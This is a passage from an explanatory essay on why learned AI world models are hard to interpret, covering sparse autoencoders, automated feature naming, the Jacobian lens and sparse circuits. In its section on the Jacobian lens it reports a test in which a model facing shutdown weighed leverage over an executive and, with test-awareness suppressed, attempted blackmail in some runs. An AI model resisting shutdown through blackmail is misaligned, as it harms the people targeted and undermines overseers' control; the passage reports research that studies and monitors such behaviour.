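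### Opacity without learning from scratch

A world model could be opaque even if it were innate. Suppose the nativists had been right, and evolution had wired adult concepts of faces, tools and cheating into the cortex before birth. An engineer who copied that cortex into a computer would have a working world model immediately, but she would still have to work out which cells stood for cheating. Natural selection preserves wiring that helps an animal reproduce, whether or not anyone can tell what the wiring is for.

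Neuroscientists also face opacity in the parts of the brain that do not learn from scratch. The mouse brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird is innate, but researchers still had to discover what it does.

Learning from scratch is not necessary for opacity, although it makes the problem bigger. Innate content must fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, whereas learned content arrives through the senses and has no such limit. Innate content would also be similar across a species, so a label that researchers worked out for one brain would be a good guide to the next, but learned content depends on each individual's experience. Engineers could reduce this variation by copying one trained AGI many times, at least until the copies had learned different things.

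This makes the dispute about newborn brains less important for safety. Even if infants turned out to be born able to distinguish animate from inanimate things, the cortex would have only a little less to learn, and engineers would still have no labels.

### Learning from scratch without opacity

One of Byrnes's examples shows that learning from scratch is not sufficient for opacity either. A blank flash drive learns from scratch by his definition, yet its owner can read every file on it, because people wrote the files in languages and formats that other people know. Byrnes could fairly answer that humans put that content in. But then opacity depends on where the content came from, and a system can learn from scratch whether or not humans wrote the content.

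A small decision tree is a harder case for him, because an algorithm finds the tree's content for itself. A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. The restaurant chain that wants to predict sales at possible new sites might have a table of its existing restaurants, with columns such as "unemployment rate", "average local restaurant rating" and "grocery prices", and a last column that records whether sales were high or low. A typical tree-learning algorithm works as follows.

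1. It tries every column with every possible cut-off value, and keeps the question that best separates the high-selling restaurants from the rest.
2. It divides the restaurants into two groups according to the answer.
3. It repeats the process within each group, and stops when further questions would hardly improve the predictions.

A decision tree might learn the rule that sales will be high where the average rating is above 4.2 and unemployment is below 6%. The system learned this from scratch, since no programmer wrote the rule and there was no tree or useful prediction before training. A manager can still read the rule in a few seconds. However, humans did supply the column headings.

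Changing one feature of this example at a time shows what makes a learned system hard to read.

- **Remove the headings.** The rule now predicts high sales if column 2 is above 4.2 and column 1 is below 6. The manager can still apply it to any site but can't tell what it is about.
- **Restore the headings and make the tree enormous.** With a million questions about thousands of columns, each question is clear, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind or say how it would treat an unusual town without running it.
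- **Keep the tree small and mix the columns.** If the algorithm receives random combinations of the columns, as in pattern separation, a question might ask whether 0.31 times unemployment minus 1.7 times the rating plus 0.02 times grocery prices is greater than 0.8. All the names are there and the tree is short, but it's hard to see what the question is testing.

Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends on three premises: no human named the content, there is a lot of it, and its format does not show what it means. Learning from scratch makes the first premise likely, because the learner, not a person, creates the content. It also makes a very large store of content possible. It does not directly affect the format, because engineers can choose a learner that produces trees, graphs or layers of weights.

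Names can also be too low-level to be of much use. Each pixel in a camera-based system's input can be named by its row and column, but these names don't help anyone find the concept of a mortgage in its world model. Johannes Mayer, an independent AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*. He thinks a world model would be uninterpretable by default because of its size, even if it had interpretable low-level labels.

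However, people can work on some large models even though no single person may understand the whole. In a discussion of the same question, one participant gave the examples of the Unity game engine and RenderMan, the software behind Pixar's animated films, which model how objects move and how light behaves. But people wrote this software, and they chose its names and how to divide it into parts. A cortex-like model would be at least as large, without names or divisions chosen by people.

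### A legible learner and its illegible product

Mayer wants to design the algorithms of intelligence directly, instead of having training "grow" the system, so that people can reason about it. Byrnes replied in the comments that either programmers must write "tires are black" and every other fact into the source code, which is hopelessly impractical, or a learning algorithm must work out such facts from unlabelled data, which will produce a giant data structure in which one numbered entity implies another. Mayer chose the second option. He said that, ideally, the procedure that builds the world model would have no unlabelled parameters, but the resulting model would have many.

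Byrnes replied that machine learning already works like this. He divides a learning system into an information repository, a learning algorithm that updates it and an inference algorithm that queries it. Humans write legible code that specifies both algorithms and the full range of things the repository could hold. After the learning algorithm has run for a while, only the repository's actual contents are inscrutable.

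In the main training phase of a large language model, the repository is the set of weights. The learning algorithm is backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. The inference algorithm is the forward pass, the arithmetic that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Both procedures are well understood. Byrnes says that a designer could replace the weights with a graph of facts, or use a search through possible moves as the inference algorithm, and the same three-part description would apply. He expects the description to also fit the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the world.

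So engineers can understand everything they wrote and still not know what the system knows.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, drew a similar contrast before Byrnes wrote his series. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is spread over millions of weights. Researchers can teach the code to students and inspect any weight, yet they can't say how the network decides that a picture shows a cat. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning are likewise far easier to understand than what those rules produce. They suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

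Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that some knowledge can't be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried to write one. Any short list leaves out many smaller rules that would still improve a player's game. Knowledge of the everyday world is probably more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones, and nobody could work these facts out from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that someone may know megabytes about each. At one megabyte each, that would be 30 gigabytes, over thirty times the capacity of the genome.

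This supports the premise about size better than Byrnes's "millions", which was only an illustration. But content that can't be compressed can still be easy to consult. Nobody can reduce an encyclopedia to a page of rules, but a reader can find the entry on balloons in a few seconds. Lillicrap and Kording reserve the word "understanding" for a compact description of the whole system, whereas a programmer who wants an AGI to cure Alzheimer's disease only has to find a few concepts and be sure they are the right ones.

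Format matters more than length here. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can't readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people can't make sense of the compressed versions either. People can understand an encyclopedia, which is longer than a list of 100,000 numbers, so length alone does not explain the difficulty.

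ImageNet also shows that having humans label the training data can do little to make a network less opaque. People had labelled every photograph, so the network's outputs have names such as "cat", but that labelling alone doesn't give names to the units between the pixels and the outputs.

The number of weights can also be a poor guide to how much there is to interpret. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons, which would have about 25 million connections if every neuron were connected to every other. The connections follow such a regular pattern that the network's activity varies in only six independent ways, so six numbers describe its state at any moment. A cortex-like model could likewise have fewer concepts than you would expect from its number of connections, although those six numbers are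 unlabeled too.

Researchers have learned a good deal about trained networks since 2019, but they have not agreed on what would count as understanding one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has a growing collection of results but little consensus on a framework to organise them.

Mayer and Byrnes disagree about how much a legible learner helps. Mayer compares the problem to programming, where a general rule such as avoiding the "goto" command, which jumps to another part of a program, makes code easier to follow. He hopes similar rules that don't mention human concepts could make a learner produce more readable world models. Byrnes doubts this would help with safety. For example, the difference between advising a person and manipulating one is extremely important for an AGI, but it has little to do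 with whether the world model stores its facts as links in a graph or in some other form.

Finding units of content is a different task from identifying what each unit represents. The learner's rules can make units easier to find by determining what they look like, but which unit comes to represent manipulation depends on the data.

### Ten million nodes without names

In 2026, a reader suggested to Byrnes that developers could separate a brain-like world model from the part of the system that chooses actions. They could then test a plan inside the world model to see whether the plan would, say, kill 200 million people. Byrnes asked him to imagine that the world model was "some fancy cousin of a Bayes net" with 10 million unlabelled nodes and 1 billion connections.

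A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. The arrows show which variables directly affect the probability of which others. In a textbook example, the season affects whether it rains and whether someone turns on the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement is more likely to be slippery. With the vertical bar read as "given", the probability of any combination of these five variables is

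P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet).

If each variable has two possible values, these factors require 1, 2, 2, 4 and 2 numbers, or 11 in total. A table giving the probability of every combination without using the diagram would need 31. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables, which is why people use Bayes nets.

Byrnes's imaginary model consists of entries like "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with strength 0.16209". He supposes this entry means roughly that a certain brand of tyre often has a certain style of hubcap, but nobody knows that because the nodes have no labels. A plan in this model is a list of a few thousand node numbers.

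With one billion links among 10 million nodes, the model has an average of 100 outgoing and 100 incoming links per node. There are about 100 trillion possible links between different nodes, counting each direction separately, so only about one in 100,000 exists. Even so, a node's effects can spread quickly. An average node's outgoing links lead to about 100 nodes in one step, up to 10,000 in two and up to a million in three, which is a tenth of the model.

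The average also shows why Byrnes needs a "cousin" of a Bayes net. An ordinary Bayes net stores a probability for every combination of a node's direct causes. A node with 100 two-valued causes would need 2<sup>100</sup> probabilities, more than a million trillion trillion. The model must instead use a shortcut, such as storing one strength per link and combining the strengths by a formula. A reader needs the formula to tell whether 0.16209 is a probability, a small upward adjustment or something else. The engineers would know the formula because it is part of the inference algorithm.

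With the numbers and the formula, a reader could see which nodes make a given node more likely and by how much. She could also find nodes with unusually many links, and groups of nodes linked mostly to each other. She could check whether the items in a plan belong together. For example, a plan of 3,000 nodes contains about 9 million ordered pairs, so if the nodes had been picked at random, she would expect about 90 links between them. If she found 50,000, she would know that the plan was about related things. She could also run the plan forward and see which other nodes became more likely.

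She could not tell from the numbers alone that any of those nodes meant a tyre. If someone renumbered every node and updated the links to match, every calculation would come out the same. Running the plan would produce another list, in which node 7310224, say, had become very likely. She could not tell from that list whether the node stood for millions of deaths or a shortage of bread.

The reader's proposal is difficult because a simulation inside the world model produces its predictions in the world model's own terms, so people can screen plans only if they know what some of those terms mean. They wouldn't need to know all 10 million, and reliable names for catastrophic outcomes might be enough. But they would have to be confident that they had found every term that mattered, including concepts of harm that nobody had thought to look for.

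The example makes the model easier to read in one way, because it gives each concept its own node. A real cortex-like model might spread each concept over many units, which developers would first have to find. The example also makes reading harder, because it provides only a printout. With a working system, developers could show it a picture of a tyre and see which nodes responded. Having only the numbers is close to the worst case for naming nodes, and how much better people could do with the running system is a separate question.

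### Is a graph easier to read than a neural network?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that neural networks are no harder to interpret than graphs and logical rules, though many people believe they are. He thinks the sprinkler diagram looks clear because of its labels. The mathematics doesn't use the labels, and the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects productivity the next day. If the labels were replaced with random strings, the model would have the same content but would look much harder to interpret.

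Wentworth argues that interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, for example by finding a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees. A graph with labeled nodes poses the same problem, because labeling a node "tree" does not guarantee that it represents trees. In his view, neural networks have an advantage here, since their lack of labels makes it obvious that people don't know what is going on inside.

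Wentworth is right that a label on a node is only a claim about the node. He later extended the point to large programs written by people, in which variables often stop matching their names, causing bugs. But he also accepted that the problem is much worse when an algorithm generates a system than when people write one of the same size. So it matters whether people or an algorithm chose the variables, even when the mathematics is the same.

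His definition also leaves out part of what people want from interpretability, which is to understand how the parts of a system produce an output, as distinct from knowing what those parts stand for. One participant in the debate over the post argued that it would be a great advance to discover that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on a large Bayes net, even if nobody could read the net. Researchers who built a Bayes net in the first place would already know this. Similarly, Mayer thinks a system made up of entities like the numbered ones in Byrnes's dilemma would be a lot of progress, because people don't yet understand even the internal structure of neural networks. The critics have the better argument here, because a graph can help researchers find the units and trace their effects even if it doesn't help name them.

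In a review comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes agreed with its main point but thought the title was too strong. He argued that if a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000 for the same task, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the probabilistic model may still be easier in some sense, but people can't really interpret either. The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, but a developer needs the smaller number to be small enough to manage. Byrnes thinks that people find probabilistic models readable because today's examples have only a handful of parameters, and that a version scaled up to AGI would have billions of nodes and connections inferred from data.

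Mayer says that each statement in Wentworth's post is true, but that together they imply a false conclusion. His counterexample is modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. A programmer can write code to add the hours and take the remainder after dividing by 12. Mayer points out that a neural network may instead use Fourier transforms, which represent quantities as combinations of waves.

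In a simple version of that method, each hour counts as 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle. It then computes the sine and cosine of their sum using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for sines. The sum is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network compares this sum with the angle for each possible answer and chooses the closest.

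The two methods give the same answers, and both are small, but one is much easier to understand. So a system's method can affect how readable it is, even when names and size are not an issue. This refutes the strongest reading of Wentworth's title. But it also counts against the idea that ordinary code is the solution. Mayer himself says the Fourier method would be hard to understand even if someone wrote it in Python. The difficulty is in the method, and a learner that produces code might find methods that are just as strange.

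Byrnes replied that modular arithmetic isn't representative, because a simple Python program can do it with no unlabelled parameters, and no AGI could do a real-world task that way. This fits with what Lillicrap and Kording say about compression. Modular arithmetic, like tic-tac-toe, has a short exact rule. Neural networks can discover such rules during training. In grokking, a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples abruptly begins to handle new ones well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that the network's internal complexity typically falls when this happens. But a network couldn't derive the facts about balloons from any short rule.

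Mayer's other argument is that code is made of discrete steps, so people can prove things about it more easily than about a neural network, and could automatically rewrite it into an equivalent form that is easier to follow. Byrnes questioned whether anyone could realistically prove anything that would help, because the real world is not part of the formal system used for the proof, so no proof can establish what an AGI will do there. He thinks rewriting the code would only turn something "even more inscrutable" into something "inscrutable".

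Proofs could still be useful for the parts that humans wrote. Engineers might prove, for example, that the system can't carry out a plan that hasn't gone through a particular check. But if the check depends on learned content, the proof is useful for safety only if somebody knows what that content represents. Proving that a program will never set variable "qzx4471" to true doesn't help if nobody knows what the variable stands for.

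Byrnes compared two image classifiers, an example he considered more realistic than modular arithmetic. One is a convolutional network with 100 million weights, and the other is 5 million lines of Python with 1 million nonsense variable names. He said the Python program would obviously be less inscrutable, but the difference wouldn't be huge.

The example is a good argument against the view that code is automatically readable, but it is less convincing as evidence that the difference between code and weights is small. There would be 20 weights for every line of code and 100 for every variable name. A programmer could also search for every place where a variable appears, or run one function by itself. Security researchers already do similar work on commercial software, which companies often distribute without the original variable names. Their task is easier because people designed that software,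 so it contains familiar parts such as password checks.

At an hour per item, the rate assumed earlier for entries in a world model, going through 1 million variable names would take 500 working years, and going through 100 million weights one at a time would take 50,000. A company with 500 analysts could finish the names in a year, or in 40 years if each name took a 40-hour week. Byrnes made up the sizes of the two classifiers to illustrate his point, and nobody has measured the time per item for a program like this, so the example doesn't settle whether a better format would let people understand a cortex-like model.

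## How unreadable are trained transformers?

If a cortex-like world model would start out as unlabelled as any other trained network, existing networks are a guide to how much of it people could read. The best-studied are the transformers behind large language models. As of late 2026, researchers can name many of the things a transformer represents and can trace a few small computations from start to finish. They can't list everything a large model has learned, and they often can't tell a correct label for a representation from one that only sounds right.

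### What a transformer does

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. At first the list represents little more than which token it is. A series of layers then updates the list. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and another step computes something new from that token's list. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights converts the list into scores for how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

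A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Unlike the weights, they change with the text, so most attempts to read a transformer start with them. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 2,304 activations per token in its residual stream at each layer. A single activation usually responds to several unrelated things instead of representing one concept, such as dogs or mortgages.

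### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for this is superposition, the storage of more features than there are units. A feature here is a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to one recognisable thing. Suppose a network has only two units but has to represent dogs, tyres and mortgages. It could use three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

- dogs: (1, 0)
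- tyres: (−0.5, 0.87)
- mortgages: (−0.5, −0.87)

A text that is strongly about tyres might produce twice the tyre direction, which is (−1, 1.73). Someone who watched only the first unit would be confused to see it rise for dogs and fall for both tyres and mortgages. The scheme fails if all three features are equally active, because they sum to zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since most texts mention few of the things a model knows about.

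A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each z is the strength of that direction in this particular text, and b is a constant. The strengths are never negative, and most are zero. The dictionary is often 32 or more times as large as the number of activations. Nobody tells the autoencoder which directions to look for. It learns them by reducing this quantity, averaged over a great deal of text:

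‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared term measures how badly the sum reconstructs the activations. The other term is a penalty for using many directions or large strengths, and λ sets its weight. In the example with two units, the activity (−1, 1.73) can be reconstructed perfectly as twice the tyre direction, or as one part dogs, three parts tyres and one part mortgages. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the mixture, so training favours tyres alone. Some newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit, for example by keeping only the 64 largest strengths.

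### How another model names the features

A trained autoencoder produces a dictionary whose entries are numbered but unnamed, much like the ten million nodes in Byrnes's thought experiment. Unlike in the thought experiment, researchers can run the model and see when each entry becomes active. Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of entries, too many to describe by hand, so researchers usually have another language model describe them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure.

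1. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and record where a feature is active.
2. They show some of those passages to a language model and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
3. They test the description by asking a language model to use it on other passages.

The test has several forms. In detection, the language model picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, researchers mark words in each passage, and the language model judges whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. Simulation is a stricter test, because the language model has to predict how strongly the feature responds to each word, but it takes a lot of compute. Researchers often report the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

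A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't mean that the larger model uses the feature, or that the description holds for untested kinds of text.

### Dictionaries and circuits

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether this approach would work on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. Many features responded to the same thing in several languages, and some also responded to images of it. The researchers could change the model's behaviour by strengthening a feature. The best-known result was a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

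A dictionary lists features but doesn't explain how the model uses them. Anthropic's later circuit-tracing work addressed this with attribution graphs, diagrams that estimate which features caused which others as the model processed a particular prompt. Each graph therefore describes a single computation, not the whole world model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that such diagrams leave out complicated computations that researchers only partly understand, and so may partly reflect the researchers' choice of simplification.

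Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself simpler. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

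The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer has one unit that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type, and this determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then choose the wrong closing brackets. It did, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. Their account of the circuit led them to an error they hadn't known about, which is much stronger evidence for the account than plausibility alone.

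Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. At eight hours each, a million circuits would take one person 4,000 working years. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, which was not possible in ordinary transformers. But Gao and colleagues say their models are extremely inefficient to train and are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have also struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

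### Reading words from inside the model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the words the model later produces. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, so the result reflects what an activation generally disposes the model to say, even if the model doesn't say it in a given case. The method produces one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To read an activation, a researcher looks at which tokens score highest.

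Each of these directions corresponds to a token, so it is labeled from the start. In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the lens. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

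They also split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part made up only 6 to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation, but swapping it alone succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. So a small readable portion accounts for most of the model's ability to report a concept.

The same words appear to matter for reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest directions at each position, the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer many factual questions, but it did much worse on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The researchers compare this to global workspace theory, in which the brain makes a small amount of information widely available for report and reasoning while most processing is unconscious.

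The lens can also reveal words that a model doesn't write. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for words related to being tested. After that, the model explicitly said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. The lens's labels were accurate enough for the researchers to use them to change the model's behaviour.

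Still, most of the model remains unread. About 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in activity. In roughly the first third of the layers the results are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether the model or the tool is responsible. At some positions in later layers the top words make no sense either. The lens also can't show how concepts fit together. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader has to guess that the eight refers to the legs.

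Some of the unread activity probably matters little for safety. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with a sparse autoencoder, they found that the features the lens missed were mostly about grammar and other bookkeeping. But automatic processing can also involve skill. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a story in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model was using the story's tense without representing the word for it in a readable form.

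People also have practised skills that they can't put into words. Most fluent speakers follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state, and Byrnes's charismatic salesperson has thousands of implicit rules of thumb. If a cortex-like model also kept its practised skills outside the readable portion, a tool like the lens would miss the entries that Byrnes expects to be hardest to describe. Gurnee and colleagues similarly worry that the lens could miss misaligned behaviour that training has made automatic.

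### Why a convincing name can be wrong

A more basic problem with sparse autoencoders is that they can produce plausible features that don't come from anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model name and score 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models', especially in the larger models.

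A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so the names given to its features can't have described learned knowledge. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text may supply the structure. A rare word produces a recognisable input pattern, which a random network may largely preserve. But features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. So although the average score was misleading, a measure of how abstract the features were could still distinguish trained models from random ones.

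Researchers can also test an autoencoder on data whose true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In their more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder each captured 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all of the recovered features were common ones.

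This pattern is a problem for a developer who needs one particular concept. Alzheimer's disease comes up in very little of what people write, and the concept of an unusual way to deceive a user might be rarer still. An autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activity well on average and have no feature for either.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions in which some parts were kept random or nearly random. The restricted versions did nearly as well on the standard tests.

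| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Restricted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that good scores on these tests are not enough to establish that a dictionary contains the model's real concepts. The ordinary autoencoders may still have learned something. Even in one restricted version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

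The features in a dictionary also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. On the model Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

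Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more encouraging results. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and parts of the network, so the higher figure is not evidence of progress. More usefully, Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group hardly ever did.

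The features in the unstable group mattered less. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, they also covered much the same region of the model's activity in each run, though the individual features divided it differently. The researchers collected features from several runs and kept the ones that recurred, which produced a more stable dictionary without making its reconstructions worse.

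A stable feature can still have a misleading name. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that researchers named the Golden Gate Bridge feature after the texts that activated it most strongly. Most of the time when the feature is active, it is active more weakly, on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. These weaker activations would matter a great deal to a programmer who wanted to build a goal around the feature, because the goal would apply to them too.

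Practical tasks are a more demanding test of sparse autoencoders than plausible descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues list several studies in which the autoencoders performed poorly on such tasks, including a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A developer with a feature called "Alzheimer's disease" would therefore need more than a good score to trust the label. She could retrain the autoencoder to see whether the feature reappears, look at what the feature does when weakly active, and change its strength to see whether the model's statements about the disease change accordingly. Each check takes time and can reveal a bad label, but none would reveal a concept that the dictionary had missed.

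### Can machines name millions of concepts?

Byrnes objects to relying on interpretability partly because a world model has too many entries for anyone to examine. The obvious reply is to automate the naming. At an hour per feature, one person would need 17,000 working years to name the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary. If a language model took ten seconds per feature, a thousand copies working in parallel would finish in about four days. The ten seconds is an assumption, but even at a hundred times that, the job would take only a little over a year. Researchers also choose the size of a dictionary, so 34 million is not a count of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

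The number of entries is therefore a weaker objection than it looks, at least if the model's weights stay fixed during the naming. Developers can also search the list for the few concepts their goals depend on and examine those by hand, rather than read every name.

Names generated automatically can still be wrong. If only 1% were wrong, a dictionary of 34 million features would contain 340,000 wrong names. People could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. Checking 1,000 names at an hour each would take one person half a working year. If about a tenth of them were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. But a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss any particular feature that mattered, and it wouldn't show which of the unchecked names were wrong. The scores in the studies above don't measure this error rate, so a score of 0.90 for automatic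 descriptions doesn't mean that nine names in ten are correct.

Recent work on a different kind of automatic description gives some idea of how errors arise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One turns a list of activations into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activations closely, so nobody has to label any examples. The descriptions can be read as ordinary prose, without a dictionary. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), contrasts them with the output of earlier tools, which researchers still had to interpret.

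However, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions can make false claims about the text the model has been reading, and that these don't become less frequent with more training. The reward helps explain this, since a description only has to contain enough information to rebuild the activations, which it can do even if some details are wrong.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used up to 40 conversations to test whether a scoring model could distinguish the true account of an activation from eight alternatives. When the alternatives were accounts of other activations, the model scored the true account higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims added, it scored the true account higher only 56 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scoring model could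 therefore match accounts to activations but could hardly tell whether an account was true.

The method may improve. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended it to use activations from several layers and positions at once, and found ways to reduce the number of false claims. Results on all their tests of the descriptions improved early in training, but longer training could make some worse.

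Automated naming therefore answers much of Byrnes's worry about labour, but it raises a new worry about whether the names are reliable. It helps less with concepts that have no name in any language. A language model asked to describe one of the salesperson's rules of thumb will write a fluent description, but a reader may have no way to tell whether it is right.

### The labels people supply

Transformers have some advantages for readability that a cortex-like model might lack. Every input and output token of a language model is a piece of human writing. The network also learns from an enormous amount of human text, so people have already put many of the distinctions it learns into words. A cortex receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin and sends signals towards the muscles, and none of these signals are labeled.

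In the image classifiers described earlier, the names on the outputs did little to label the units inside. Output names can be more useful in a transformer language model, because researchers can use the Jacobian lens to trace which words the model's internal activity tends to produce. This lets them find readable words in the middle layers as well as at the input and output. It works partly because a language model's vocabulary covers most of the subjects people talk about, while a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" has far fewer names to trace.

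The contrast with brains is only partial, because people also learn language and can report many of their thoughts. A brain-like AGI that learned to speak would also connect some of its concepts to words. But a child has a working model of objects and faces before she can talk, and adults never put into words much of what they know about movement or judging people. A larger share of a cortex-like model than of a transformer could therefore be unconnected to words.

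Many language models also write out their reasoning in words before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This can make part of a long computation readable without special tools. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that models use these written steps to reach their answers. When they suppressed the readable directions inside the model, its answers to school mathematics problems worsened much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly. They infer that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

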